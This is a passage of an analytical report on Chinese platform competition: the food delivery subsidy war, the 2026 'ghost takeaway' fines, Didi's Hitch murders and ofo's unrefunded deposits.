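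Subsidies were only part of what the war cost Meituan. Caixin Global's *Meituan Swings to $3 Billion Loss as Delivery Price War Bites* (2026) reports that its core local businesses went from an operating profit of 52.4 billion yuan in 2024 to a loss of 6.9 billion in 2025. That fall of 59 billion is about 50% more than the insiders' estimate of its subsidies. Meituan also paid couriers more, and the video app Douyin was taking customers from its voucher business at the same time, so the war caused only part of the difference.

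### The retreat

All three companies' quarterly profits more than halved in the summer of 2025, and they began cutting spending in late September. Meituan's Wang Puzhong publicly called for a return to normal commercial judgment. Subsidies across the industry were lower in October and November than at the summer peak, and Meituan recovered some market share, according to TMTPost's *Meituan Rejects Price War, Confident in Food Delivery Margin*. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that spending on Taobao Flash Sale would probably fall significantly in the following quarter.

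Losses fell more slowly than the announcements suggest. Alibaba (2026) reported that its adjusted operating profit for the last quarter of 2025 was still 57% lower than a year earlier, partly because of rapid delivery. Meituan's loss per order narrowed to about 1 yuan by the end of March 2026. Its managers told analysts that it made a profit on restaurant meals again in April and May, though this excludes deliveries from shops.

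每经网 reports that this profit fell in the third quarter of 2026, when Meituan paid couriers extra to work through the summer and extended injury insurance to the whole country, but that by September it was above its second-quarter average. *“竞争格局缓和”下的美团* (高智谋, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meituan's managers still considered subsidies high compared with 2024 and expected a full return to normal to take several more quarters. Two months earlier, regulators had proposed a ban on "irrational" subsidies (Xu, 2026, *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars*).

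Alibaba was still losing money on rapid delivery in November 2026. It aims to halve those losses in the next year and make a profit in the financial year 2029, according to China Digital Retail Report's *Thoughts on Alibaba's Instant Retail*. It was also using its cash for AI. Alibaba spent 35 billion yuan on food delivery in the third quarter of 2025 and 50.5 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the same quarter of 2026, according to 王.

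### What the money bought

Estimates of market share conflict, partly because analysts may count orders or their value, and some leave out JD.com. Alibaba claimed 40% of the value of restaurant deliveries, but TechNode notes that this assumed a market of two companies. Jiang Fan, who runs Alibaba's e-commerce business, said in the summer of 2025 that Taobao Flash Sale led the market if one counted only orders delivered to customers' doors. Caixin Global's *Meituan Warns of Loss as High as $3.5 Billion Amid Subsidy War* (2026) gives Meituan a higher share than any other estimate made after the war began.

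| Estimate | Date | Meituan | Alibaba | JD.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, quoted by Yang | Before February 2025 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| JPMorgan, quoted by Sixth Tone | Late 2025 | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Caixin Global | 2025 | 55–58% | 35–37% | 5–8% |
| Zhang and Song | End of 2025 | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| Meituan insider's order counts, quoted by Wang | Early 2026 | 52% | 40% | 7% |
| Brokers, quoted by China Digital Retail Report | November 2026 | 49–53% | 41% | not given |

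Only Zhang and Song estimate JD.com's market share at more than 8%. Their figure of 19% would fit the weeks when JD.com was delivering 25 million orders a day better than the end of 2025. By the other estimates, Meituan lost 17 to 26 percentage points of the market, mostly to Alibaba.

By the insider estimates, Alibaba spent 70 billion yuan to raise its market share from 25% to about 41%, and JD.com spent 35 billion to go from nothing to about 8%. Each paid roughly 4.4 billion yuan per percentage point. Before the war, platforms made a profit of about one yuan an order. At that rate, and at the 124 million orders a day that the Meituan insider counted in early 2026, platforms would together earn about 45 billion yuan a year, or 0.45 billion per percentage point of the market. Alibaba and JD.com would need almost ten years of normal delivery profits to recover their spending, even ignoring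 interest and assuming that nobody starts another subsidy war.

So the spending made sense only if meals brought in other business, or if a company feared losing its existing customers by staying out. Alibaba's managers argue that meals did bring in other business. In the September quarter of 2025, Alibaba's income from merchants' advertising and commissions rose 10%. Alibaba attributed this mainly to charging merchants more, but said food delivery had also brought more people into the Taobao app and raised some extra revenue.

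The effect was harder to see a year later. Alibaba's *2026年六月底止季度業績公告* (2026) shows the same income falling by 7%, or rising by 1% excluding an accounting change. That 1% is less than a billion yuan a quarter, a small return on 70 billion. The accounts don't show whether Alibaba would have done worse without the extra visitors, but its managers had promised more than a barely growing business.

### Customers and restaurants

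Customers got the most obvious benefit. If the three companies together averaged 150 million orders a day from April to December 2025, which is plausible given the pre-war level and the summer peak, subsidies of 145 billion yuan come to about 3.5 yuan an order. Customers may not have received all of it, since the insiders' totals may include payments to couriers and merchants. But 3.5 yuan is a large discount on a cheap lunch and could be most of the price of a milk tea.

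Much of the saving was temporary. 每经网 reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the average order cost more than a year earlier and cheap orders made up a smaller share of the total. Some of the growth in orders lasted, with people placing 124 million a day in early 2026, about 40% more than before the war, although the two counts come from different sources and may not cover the same things.

Restaurants paid for part of those discounts, sometimes without agreeing to. Feng, citing an investigation by the state-owned Shanghai Securities News, reports that Alibaba's Taobao Flash Sale cut the price of the 18-yuan dumplings to 1.25 yuan without the restaurant's consent. Meituan paid the restaurant 5,000 yuan for the information and reported Alibaba to the regulator. Although Meituan's motive was plainly to hurt a competitor, the regulator upheld the complaint and penalised Alibaba in March 2026.

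Most restaurants probably chose to join the promotions because staying out looked worse. The Fudan University study found that the subsidies increasingly drew customers away from dining in, according to Sixth Tone. A restaurant that refused to discount therefore risked losing dine-in customers, as well as delivery orders, to neighbours offering coupons.

In the study, orders rose 7% and income fell 4%, so each order brought in about 10% less. The effect on profit could be much larger. Suppose a restaurant sold 100 orders a day at 20 yuan each and spent 10 yuan an order on ingredients and packaging, leaving 1,000 yuan a day for rent, wages and profit. With 107 orders and 1,920 yuan of income, it spends 1,070 on ingredients and packaging and has 850 left. If rent and wages cost 800 yuan a day, its profit falls by three quarters, from 200 yuan to 50. The Fudan team, which assumed an unchanged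 margin, estimated a much smaller fall. A restaurant with lower rent, or with spare staff to cook the extra meals, would do better.

Meituan's accounts suggest that restaurants' losses did not come from commissions. Its commission income from local businesses rose by only 1.1% in the third quarter of 2025 while the number of transactions grew steadily, so merchants were probably paying less commission per order. They spent 5.7% more on advertising in its apps. Meituan says that by September 2026 it had given 220,000 small restaurants money, supplies, equipment, software or help with refurbishment that year (勃潺, 2026, *美团2026年Q3财报*). Without the value of that help, it's impossible to tell whether it made up for more than a few days of discounts.

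Many restaurants on the apps were fake, and they could offer discounts that a business with a kitchen could not.

### Couriers and their deadlines

Demand for couriers rose, and the platforms spent more on them. Meituan's cost of revenue, which includes couriers' pay, rose from 61% of its revenue to 74% in a year, and Meituan attributed this mainly to higher bonuses for couriers. But orders had more than doubled in a few months. Unless the platforms also doubled the number of couriers, each courier was delivering more meals, and part of any rise in earnings paid for that extra work. Yu reports that the government was already warning about couriers' health in July 2025.

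A week after it started recruiting restaurants, JD.com said it would gradually begin to pay social insurance and housing fund contributions for its full-time couriers and would bear the whole cost. Most Chinese couriers work without an employment contract, so nobody pays these contributions for them. JD.com planned to hire 100,000 full-time couriers, but the promise did not cover its casual couriers.

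Meituan followed with cheaper benefits for more people. In October 2025, when it was still losing money on every order, it extended a subsidy for couriers' pension insurance to the whole country. Its injury insurance covered 17 provinces and cities at the time and reached the rest of the country in July 2026. 每经网's *美团2026年三季报* (2026) reports that Meituan had also improved its help for couriers with serious illnesses. Competition for couriers may well have sped up these changes, though the government was also pressing for better coverage.

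None of this shows whether couriers' work became safer. Meituan's review of its business for the third quarter of 2025 lists work meals, health checks and rest stations for couriers, but contains no figures for accidents, hours or average pay. The best-known accident figures date from the first half of 2017. *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, an investigation published by the Chinese magazine *Renwu* in September 2020, cited Shanghai police data showing that an accident killed or injured a courier in the city every two and a half days on average.

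*Renwu* connected the accidents to the software that set couriers' deadlines. It reported that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. The software estimated delivery times from earlier trips. Couriers who missed a deadline lost money, so many rode against the traffic or ran red lights. The software then used their faster times to set shorter deadlines, which made it harder for other couriers to deliver on time without breaking the rules.

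The companies responded within a day or so. Ele.me said it would add a button to let customers give a courier five or ten more minutes, and Meituan promised couriers eight minutes of leeway. Both measures extended the deadline but didn't change how the software learned. In 2021 the government told platforms not to base their requirements on the strictest result an algorithm could produce.

During the subsidy war Meituan dropped its fines for late deliveries. A 虎嗅网 column presents this as a concession forced by the competition. JD.com's offer to couriers makes that explanation plausible, although the column isn't a strong source and gives Meituan a pre-war market share of 90%, where JPMorgan had 75%. But in the quarter when its losses peaked, Meituan was selling customers an "On-time Guarantee" and a faster service in which a courier carries one order at a time. Couriers who no longer pay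 fines may still have a reason to hurry if the company has promised the customer a delivery time.

In August 2026 每经网 reported that Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD.com would all stop the delivery clock in Beijing while a courier waits at a red light. Running the light would then no longer help a courier meet the deadline. But platforms generally pay couriers by the delivery, so a courier who runs the light can still fit more orders into a day.

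## Unlicensed kitchens and the 2026 ghost takeaway fines

On 12 July 2025, a week after Meituan was giving away milk tea, the market regulator in Beijing's Haidian district received the complaint about a flower stuck into a cream cake. The shop, Tian Yan Qing Shu (roughly "Sweet Words Love Letter"), claimed 378 branches and more than 10,000 orders a month, according to Xinhua (2026), and displayed a food licence for each branch. Officers went to more than 20 of its Beijing addresses and found no shop at any of them. Sixth Tone's *China Hits Top Platforms With Record Fine Over Fake Cake Orders* reports that all the licences were forged and that one licence number appeared ten times in different regions.

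Chinese officials call this *ghost takeaway*. Sun Huichuan, SAMR's food safety director, described it as sellers with no licence or fixed premises using false papers and addresses to pass as ordinary restaurants (澎湃新闻's *市监总局：7家电商平台“幽灵外卖”系列案共罚没35.97亿元* (2026)). SAMR took over the case in August 2025 and brought in more than 200 officers from across the country, with a separate team for each of seven platforms.

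### From a 252-yuan order to an 80-yuan cake

A ghost shop sells cakes that other kitchens bake. It lists itself on a delivery or shopping app with a forged licence and an invented address. When a customer orders at full price, the shop posts the order on a *transfer platform*, an app where sellers pass orders on to other businesses. The platform in this case was Zhuandanbao. Kitchens bid for the job, and the lowest bidder bakes and delivers the cake. The customer can't know who made it or whether that kitchen has a licence. Investigators worked this out by ordering cakes and tracing the orders.

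In one order whose details SAMR published, the customer paid about 252 yuan for a cake, and three kitchens offered to make it for 100, 90 and 80 yuan (Zhang, 2026, *‘Ghost Shops’ Land Pinduoduo, Other Chinese E-Commerce Giants With Over USD500 Million*). *没有厨房的“幽灵生意”，这次彻底凉了*, from the restaurant trade outlet 红餐网 (2026), gives a more exact split.

| Who received the money | Amount | Share of the price |
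|---|---|---|
| Ghost shop | 122.00 yuan | 48% |
| Kitchen that made the cake | 76.80 yuan | 30% |
| App where the customer ordered | 50.40 yuan | 20% |
| Remainder, probably Zhuandanbao's fee | 3.20 yuan | 1% |

Yicai's Zhang writes that Zhuandanbao received 55 yuan, but the amounts add up only if most of that went to the app where the customer ordered. The remaining 3.20 yuan is exactly 4% of the winning bid, so it looks like a transfer fee. Both articles say the kitchen had 76.80 yuan left after delivery, but 3.20 yuan would hardly pay a courier. The kitchen may therefore have paid for delivery out of its 76.80 yuan, which would fit Sixth Tone's statement that kitchens usually ended up with about 20% of the price.

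The kitchen therefore had at most 76.80 yuan for cream, flour, fruit, a box, wages and rent. SAMR's example omits the cost of the ingredients, but a kitchen that wanted to use better ones had to bid higher and would probably have lost the order. Restaurants in the food delivery war were squeezed for a different reason. Here the customer paid a high price and the published split shows no platform subsidy, but the kitchen got little because the ghost shop kept almost half.

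Other sellers did use very low prices. *巨额重罚后，警惕“幽灵外卖”隐形变异* (中国消费者报, 2026) quotes a manager at a bakery chain with more than 200 shops who had seen six-inch cakes in Guangzhou for 6.90 yuan including delivery, which is less than delivery alone would cost. The manager said these sellers were buying sales figures and good reviews, because the apps gave more prominence to shops with low prices and many orders. Once a shop ranked highly, it could charge new customers more.

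Cakes suited the scheme particularly well. Customers choose them from photographs and don't expect to eat on the premises. They also buy cakes so rarely that a shop loses few repeat orders over a bad review. A shop with too many bad reviews could close and register under another name.

### The penalties of 17 April 2026

Wallstreetcn's *7 Platforms Fined Nearly 3.6 Billion Yuan* (2026), citing the official notice, reports that SAMR found all seven platforms had failed to check food sellers' licences properly. SAMR also found that they had signed cooperation agreements with transfer platforms, although they knew or should have known that passing orders on harmed consumers. The second finding is more serious because signing a contract is deliberate, whereas a busy company can miss a forged document. The rules for online catering also forbid restaurants to hand their orders to other businesses.

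Investigators counted 67,604 ghost shops and more than 3.6 million transferred orders. Both numbers are probably too low for ghost takeaway as a whole, because Sun said that the shops were all cake sellers and 红餐网 reports that the orders came from a single transfer platform. The average was about 53 orders a shop, so many of the shops must have done little business. All the orders together were a tiny fraction of one day's restaurant deliveries at that summer's peak.

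The penalties came to 3.597 billion yuan, the most under the Food Safety Law since it took effect in 2009.

| Company | Penalty | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pinduoduo | 1,522 million yuan | 42% |
| Meituan | 746 million yuan | 21% |
| JD.com | 635 million yuan | 18% |
| Alibaba (Taobao Flash Sale, Taobao and Tmall) | 630 million yuan | 18% |
| Douyin | about 64 million yuan | 2% |

Douyin's figure is the total minus the other figures. SAMR also barred the platforms from adding cake shops for three to nine months, and fined their legal representatives and food safety directors a combined 19.6874 million yuan. Que Zibing, a researcher at Renmin University of China, told Chinese media that regulators had not previously fined the heads of platforms over online food delivery.

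The law sets such personal fines at one to ten times what the person earned from the company in the previous year. Pinduoduo's food safety director has to pay 2,658,400.50 yuan, according to the decision reproduced in Deep News' *PDD Penalized for "Ghost Takeout" Violations* (2026). SAMR's evidence included Pinduoduo's written procedures for reviewing food sellers. The decision cites a "significant" risk to food safety but doesn't mention anyone falling ill.

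### What a licence check would have cost

Guangzhou's market regulator advises platforms to check whether a shop's licence is genuine, whether the shop exists and whether its address matches the one on the licence. In June 2026 a reporter for 中国消费者报 made the same checks on a handful of Beijing cake shops, comparing their licences with public databases and visiting the addresses. Six shops were open and their papers matched. A seventh had valid papers but was closed on both visits, though it told the reporter through the app that it was taking orders.

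The platforms haven't published what such checks cost, so this is a rough estimate. If a clerk who costs 40 yuan an hour needs five minutes to look up a licence, each lookup costs 3.33 yuan, and the 50.40 yuan that the app earned on one cake would pay for 15 of them. If a visit to the premises costs 150 yuan, the commission on three cakes would cover it. Checking a million restaurants would cost about 3 million yuan by database or 150 million yuan in person, and the higher figure is less than 0.4% of Meituan's estimated subsidies for the last nine months of 2025.

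Some checks would have been even cheaper. For example, software could have searched a platform's own records and flagged any licence number that several shops were using.

The checkers' wages were therefore probably not the main reason to skip checks, which also delay new sellers and turn some away. 凤凰网重庆's *严查资质造假、过期原料、掺假宣传……重庆再曝40起网络餐饮典型违法案例* (2026) describes a Chongqing takeaway whose owner bought a forged licence to start taking orders sooner. The shop passed Meituan's check and traded for eight days before it obtained a real licence. A stricter platform would have gone without the shop for those eight days, and the owner might have joined a rival in the meantime. Every extra seller gives customers more choice, and a ghost shop pays commission like any other. Some ghost shops also paid the apps for prominence.

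Platforms had little to gain from customers by checking licences strictly, because a forged licence looks just like a real one on a phone screen. Diners who would have paid a little more for properly checked restaurants couldn't tell which app had them. A platform that spent money on checks would therefore have won few customers by doing so, whereas everyone could see the size of its coupons.

By law, a platform that fails to check licences faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan. Before this case, the maximum had little effect, according to 红餐网. The app in SAMR's example would have earned 200,000 yuan in commission from about 4,000 such cakes. This time the penalties reached billions of yuan because SAMR based them on the number of shops that each platform had failed to check.

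Checking was harder before regulators gave platforms access to verified electronic licences, but that doesn't explain why the platforms signed agreements with the companies that passed the orders on. Sun said that access to the licences had made checks faster, and that any platform that still let forgeries through would be breaking the law deliberately.

### Pinduoduo's resistance

Lou Sihan, a SAMR researcher, said the hardest part of the investigation was getting the platforms' data. Some platforms encrypted information or blocked access to it. Others told officers that their systems were being upgraded or that they kept no local backups.

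Pinduoduo went furthest in obstructing the investigation. One employee disputed whether the officers had legal authority over the company. When officers tried to enter one of its offices, staff deliberately shut a door on them, leaving one official with a fractured left index finger and a bruised right ankle. Investigators returned with local law enforcement to ask about the violence. During the questioning, an employee showed a colleague a sheet of paper that read "silence" and "don't speak", then crumpled it up and ate it when the officers noticed.

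This behaviour may be part of the reason Pinduoduo paid so much more than the others. A digest published with Caixin's *Sweeping Probe Exposes China’s ‘Ghost Takeout’ Scam* (2026), and labelled as AI-generated, gives Pinduoduo 9,463 ghost shops. That would be 14% of the shops but 42% of the fines, or about 160,000 yuan a shop, near the top of the legal range. The other companies would have paid about 36,000 yuan for each of the remaining 58,141 shops, below the legal minimum of 50,000. Either SAMR didn't fine the platforms for every shop or the digest's number is incomplete, so Pinduoduo's large fine is weak evidence that it had the most ghost shops.

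### How far competition explains it

Caixin blames "cutthroat competition among e-commerce platforms" for the food safety risks. SAMR takes a similar view, and at a briefing on 7 July 2026 its officials listed the ghost takeaway case among the results of their campaign against involution (马, 2026, *7家平台被罚超35亿，市场监管总局上半年重拳整治“内卷式”竞争*). A commentary quoted by CNN argued that price competition had forced food businesses to sacrifice quality.

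This fits the kitchens, which had to underbid one another for each cake, much better than it fits Pinduoduo. Pinduoduo was not a main party to the food delivery war, and it made a net profit of 27.18 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to *因190条违法广告，拼多多又“栽跟头”* (丁, 2026). The fine was equal to about five days of that profit. A Ground News summary, which is also machine-made, puts the illegal gains that SAMR confiscated from Pinduoduo at 5.85 million yuan, or 0.02% of that quarter's profit. Pinduoduo could easily have afforded the checks, and it gained very little money from the fake shops.

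Pinduoduo's vetting was poor in other parts of its business too. In 2026 a Shanghai regulator fined it 540,000 yuan for 190 illegal advertisements on its app, including one for a product that supposedly made people grow five centimetres in a month. The regulator couldn't base the fine on what Pinduoduo earned from the advertisements because the company didn't record it separately. Carelessness about who pays to sell on the app would explain both cases, even without a subsidy war.

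Pinduoduo's profits count against the idea that losses drove it to skip checks, but it may have skipped them to get more sellers than its rivals. It competes with Taobao and JD.com for shoppers and sellers, and it fought Meituan over groceries in 2020 and 2021. Evidence from more than one case is needed to tell whether thin margins generally cause shortcuts.

The dates also show that the food delivery war didn't create ghost takeaways. 红餐网 traces them to the years when delivery apps were first expanding rapidly, without naming a year. The Chongqing owner bought the forged licence in October 2024, four months before JD.com began recruiting restaurants. That shop was a real business in a hurry, not a ghost takeaway, but its forgery passed the same kind of check. SAMR called Pinduoduo's violations prolonged. However, competition was also fierce when the delivery apps were first expanding, so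 an older race for customers may have set the low standard that the platforms kept.

The war could also have made an existing problem worse. JD.com's penalty was slightly larger than Alibaba's, though by most estimates JD.com had a far smaller share of the food delivery market. A newcomer signing up restaurants as fast as it could might well have checked them less carefully. But SAMR fined JD.com's e-commerce business, which may have listed cake shops long before JD.com began delivering meals. SAMR's published findings don't include the dates on which the 67,604 shops joined each platform. A jump in sign-ups after February 2025 would suggest that the war contributed.

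## Two later failures: Didi's carpool murders and ofo's deposits

The timing is clearer for Didi than for the cake shops. By August 2016 it had absorbed both of its main rivals and held most of the country's ride-hailing market. In May 2018, almost two years later, a driver for Hitch, its carpool service, killed a passenger, and another Hitch driver killed a passenger that August. The same year, ofo ran out of cash while it still owed millions of customers their deposits.

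### How Didi promoted Hitch

Didi launched Hitch in June 2015, according to Caixin Global's *China's Didi Faces Reckoning* (2018). Car owners offered seats to people going the same way, for less than a taxi fare. Didi subsidised the first rides and gave some away, and daily trips began to fall when it cut the subsidies. Huang Jieli, who ran Hitch, noticed that women were 10% more likely than men to get a ride from the mostly male drivers. She let users see each other's gender and photo and tag each other with descriptions, many of them about women's looks.

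Didi's advertising took the same approach. Quartz's *Didi's sexually aggressive ads have come back to haunt it* verified several ads, including a series from August 2015 that presented Hitch as a way to get a date. Another ad showed women explaining why a driver should waive their fare, one of them by pointing to her low-cut dress. Drivers could read a passenger's tags, such as "long legs", and state whether they preferred to carry men or women. Didi told Quartz that it began removing unsuitable ads in early 2016, but the tags and photos stayed in the app until May 2018.

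Hitch grew after the change, reaching a billion trips in three years, according to Fortune's *China's Didi Chuxing Suspends Carpool Service After Woman Is Killed* (2018). The photos and tags attracted users as free rides had, but at almost no cost to Didi.

Didi judged itself by scale and growth. Xinmin Evening News (2018), a Shanghai newspaper, cites media reports that an internal Didi safety meeting heard the number of trips per incident of death or injury, but that no business unit had a target for reducing deaths. That account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Didi's promise after the second killing to put safety ahead of growth, which Pandaily's *DiDi Apologizes for Safety Lapses and Vows Stronger Safety Systems* describes.

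### What Didi knew before each killing

Didi had known for years that some of its drivers committed crimes. Fortune covered the subject in May 2016, when Didi was raising $2 billion and still fighting Uber. In 2018 a Beijing court published an account of criminal cases involving Didi drivers, and Xinmin Evening News reported that there were far more than the public had realised. Ride-hailing companies elsewhere had similar problems, and Caixin Global notes that Uber and Lyft were involved in more than 100 cases of sexual assault or abuse. Two murders in about a billion trips is a very low rate and doesn't show that Hitch was more dangerous than a taxi, so the case against Didi depends on what it did with the warnings it received.

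On 6 May 2018 a 21-year-old flight attendant disappeared in Zhengzhou after taking a ride from an airport hotel with Hitch, Didi's carpool service. Police found her body two days later and the suspect's body in a river that weekend. The suspect had been using his father's account. Didi told TechNode (2018) that the father had passed its checks, including a criminal record check, and admitted that the facial recognition meant to catch such a substitution at night had not started. Didi had also mishandled an earlier harassment complaint against the account after five phone calls went unanswered, according to Sixth Tone's *Didi Suspends Services Following Woman's Death*.

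Didi suspended Hitch for a week, removed the tags and photos, and made the facial check compulsory. Caixin Global's *Didi Bans Drivers From Opposite-Sex Passengers After Killing* (2018) reports that in June it limited late-evening and early-morning rides to drivers and passengers of the same sex. At an internal meeting after the killing, managers asked the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, whether the company had given up safety for growth. Dai's *One year after two deaths plunged Didi into a safety crisis* describes the two as listening calmly and acknowledging the concerns. Several drivers later told Caixin Global that the tags and photos had quietly come back shortly before the second killing.

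The second driver was a 27-year-old man surnamed Zhong. He had registered with his own identity card and licence, had no criminal record and passed the facial check on the morning of the killing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Didi rocked by second passenger killing in three months*. He then altered his number plate. The checks that Didi had tightened in May worked as intended but did not stop him, because he was using his real identity.

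Didi could have stopped Zhong by acting on a complaint made the day before the murder. Another passenger had reported that he pressed her to sit in the front seat, drove her to a remote place and followed her after she got out. According to Fortune (2018), customer service promised her an answer within two hours and didn't give one. Didi admitted that it had not investigated, and Zhong kept taking bookings.

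A contractor that handled Didi's customer service told Caixin Global how such a complaint could get lost. Front-line staff typed keywords from each complaint into a database and passed the complaint along a chain of colleagues. Words such as "robbery" or "rape" were supposed to send it straight to security specialists. Zhong's earlier passenger had described frightening behaviour, but perhaps without using any of those keywords. The contractor also said that a problem mentioned in only one complaint got little attention.

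On 24 August a 20-year-old woman got into Zhong's car at about one in the afternoon. She texted a friend for help at about two and was dead before four. A man who said he was her friend contacted customer service seven times, and the staff told him they had no authority to act. Didi said in its defence that it couldn't verify callers and could give a driver's details only to the police. The rule is sensible because a stalker could also claim to be a friend, but the police say they too had to wait nearly two hours. Even a quick answer might have come too late to save her. If Didi had suspended Zhong the previous day, it would have lost one of the 21 million drivers it had that summer.

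### The apology and the inspection

Didi had apologised after the May killing in the company's name, but Cheng and Liu signed the late August apology themselves. They wrote that "We raced non-stop riding on the force of breathless expansion and capital". The admission could only hurt Didi with regulators, which makes it more credible than most corporate statements. It was also fairly kind to Didi. Expansion may explain the overloaded complaints system, but Didi deliberately chose to show drivers photos of female passengers, and advertised that it did.

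Ten government departments inspected Didi and seven other ride-hailing companies in September. They found 33 problems at Didi in seven areas, including frequent illegal operations and weak emergency measures, according to Zhang (2018), in *Chinese Authorities Fine Didi Executives, Keep Car-Pooling Service Off the Roads*. Wang (2018), in *Didi's hitch service remains suspended; more changes sought*, adds that unauthorised drivers and vehicles were still on the platform and that its alarms and emergency response were inefficient. The authorities said they would fine Didi and some of its executives but did not disclose the amounts. They also ordered the other seven companies, including Meituan's ride-hailing service, to correct safety problems, so at least some failings were common in the industry.

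Caixin Global had already found one way that unauthorised drivers got onto Didi. Groups on the messaging service QQ offered to register people with false details, or to wipe the penalty points from a driver's record for 600 to 1,500 yuan. One group had been operating since 2014. The manager of a car rental company guessed that only one in ten Didi drivers in Beijing met the requirement that drivers be registered residents of the city. This is weak evidence about safety, because coming from another province doesn't make a driver dangerous, but a company that didn't enforce the residence rule may not have enforced the others. Turning drivers away meant fewer cars and longer waits for passengers.

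### What changed before Hitch returned

Hitch was unavailable for almost 15 months. In December 2018 Didi created two senior safety posts. *Didi's Controversial Hitch Service Proposes Improvements Despite Having No Timeline for Relaunch* (Li and Qian, 2019) lists five planned changes that the new head of Hitch, Zhang Rui, published in April 2019. Hitch would restrict drivers' routes, drop its social features, screen new drivers more strictly, send safety complaints to specialists and manage emergencies better. The first two changes would limit what Hitch could be used for, and the fourth would address the failure that had let Zhong keep driving.

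By July 2019 Didi had removed more than 306,000 drivers as unqualified or fraudulent, set up a safety team of over 2,500 people and added 9,000 customer service staff, according to TechNode (2019). In October Didi said that it handled safety complaints within ten minutes of passing them to its emergency team (Yicai Global's *Didi Wraps Up Safety Revamp Within Time Limit, It Says*). These are the company's own figures, and Didi had an interest in reopening Hitch.

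Didi's carpool service returned in three cities on 20 November 2019, with limited hours and only for trips under 50 kilometres. Didi had first planned shorter hours for women than for men, but it withdrew the plan after two days of public anger. Its records showed that complaints of a sexual nature were 45% higher between 8 pm and 11 pm than earlier in the day, according to the South China Morning Post. But the plan would have addressed harassment by limiting when women could use the service.

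According to Hitch's first safety report, described in Sixth Tone's *Didi Hitch Releases First Safety Report After 2018 Passenger Deaths*, 317,792 would-be drivers failed the new checks. But only 7% of passengers shared their location with a friend through the app, and 643 noticed that the number plate didn't match the one in the app and got in anyway. Didi therefore couldn't rely on passengers to protect themselves, even after two widely publicized murders.

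### ofo's cheap bicycles

Bicycle hire grew even faster than ride-hailing had. The World Economic Forum's *Grab and go* (2017) reports that Mobike raised more than $300 million and ofo $450 million in the first months of 2017. An interviewee told Fortune (2019) that investors pushed the companies to enter more cities and put out more bicycles without working out when they would break even.

According to Beijing Review, a Mobike cost more than 2,000 yuan and had a GPS transmitter that let users find and reserve it on a map, while an ofo cost about 270 yuan. An older estimate in Quartz put a standard Mobike at 3,000 yuan, though Mobike said the cost had since fallen. A professor in the same article assumed four half-hour rides a day at one yuan each. The table applies that assumption, and a more pessimistic one, to all three costs. It leaves out repairs, staff and free rides, so the real payback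 times were longer.

| Bicycle | Cost | Days to earn it back at four rides a day | Days at one ride a day | Bicycles per billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ofo | 270 yuan | 68 | 270 | 3.7 million |
| Mobike, Beijing Review's figure | 2,000 yuan | 500 | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| Mobike, older estimate | 3,000 yuan | 750 | 3,000 | 333,000 |

In a race to cover cities, ofo's choice of cheaper bicycles made sense. The $450 million would have bought about 11 million of them but only 1.5 million of Mobike's. Because a bicycle earned back its price in ten weeks, it didn't need to last long, and ofo had less reason to repair it.

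There is little evidence about the condition of ofo's bicycles. A Shanghai resident complained in Sinosplice's *Ofo Rental Bikes Are Getting OWNED* (2017) that there was almost always something wrong with them. Many such faults don't count as shortcuts, because a rider notices a flat tyre or a missing pedal before setting off and can take another bicycle. Worn brakes could count, because a rider may not notice them before setting off, but the sources contain no figures on brake failures or injuries.

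Competition made the two firms' bicycles more alike, as Mobike later added a lighter, cheaper model, the Mobike Lite. The sturdier bicycle didn't make Mobike profitable either. But Meituan bought Mobike, while ofo stayed independent, so Mobike's customers had a wealthy owner behind their deposits. They had needed one, because complaints about slow refunds at Mobike go back at least to March 2017, according to The World of Chinese (2017).

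### The refund queue

New ofo users paid a deposit, at first 99 yuan and later 199, which they could ask for back at any time. Three deposits at the old rate, or two at the new one, covered the price of another bicycle, so ofo could have paid for much of its growth with its customers' money as long as more people joined than left.

That became harder from the second half of 2017. Many cities stopped companies from adding bicycles, and user growth slowed to 11% in the first half of 2018, according to *Bike Sharing in China*, an article on Georgetown University's law site. Most operators also began letting people register without a deposit. In the second half of 2018, ofo was reportedly late in paying its suppliers and refunding its users.

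That December, 11.7 million people were waiting for refunds, according to South China Morning Post's *Bike-sharer Ofo has nearly 12 million users waiting for deposit refunds*. Ofo owed them between 1.16 billion yuan, if each had paid a 99-yuan deposit, and 2.33 billion yuan, if each had paid 199. The queue reached nearly 16 million people in 2019, and Yicai Global's *Chinese Bike-Sharer Ofo to Need 12 Years to Refund* put the deposits at up to $465 million, slightly more than ofo had raised in its $450 million funding round.

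The 12 years in that headline imply roughly 3,500 refunds a day, which was probably optimistic. The China Project's *15 million former Ofo users still waiting for their deposit refunds* cites a customer who tracked his place in the queue. He told Phoenix Weekly that ofo had refunded about 20,000 people a day at the end of 2018 but only about ten a day by the following summer, a rate at which the queue would take more than 4,000 years to clear.

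ofo offered alternatives to cash. From March 2019 a user could exchange a 199-yuan deposit for 300 virtual coins to spend in ofo's online shop, but the goods cost extra money on top of the coins. A later scheme returned the deposit to customers who bought more than $200 worth of other products. The company was asking people who had lost 199 yuan to hand over several times as much to get it back.

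Suppliers also struggled to collect what ofo owed them. In December 2018 a Shenzhen court ordered ofo's operating company to pay the delivery firm SF 13.75 million yuan. In May 2019 a Beijing court found that the operator had no assets to seize, and on 17 June a Tianjin court reached the same conclusion in the case of Fuji-Ta, a manufacturer to which ofo owed 250 million yuan. Quartz reported that ofo's bank accounts were empty or frozen and that it had no property, cars or investments. By then, TechNode (2019) reports, courts around China had issued more than 170 enforcement orders against ofo and barred several of its executives from first-class flights and luxury hotels. ofo said it respected the ruling and was still working to return the deposits.

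None of these rulings traced the deposits, so we can only infer that ofo spent them, but the inference is strong. Refunds can't explain the missing money, because each refund reduced what ofo owed customers by the same amount as its cash. If ofo had left the remaining deposits untouched, it would have held more than a billion yuan in June 2019. The money must have gone on something else, such as bicycles, wages or suppliers.

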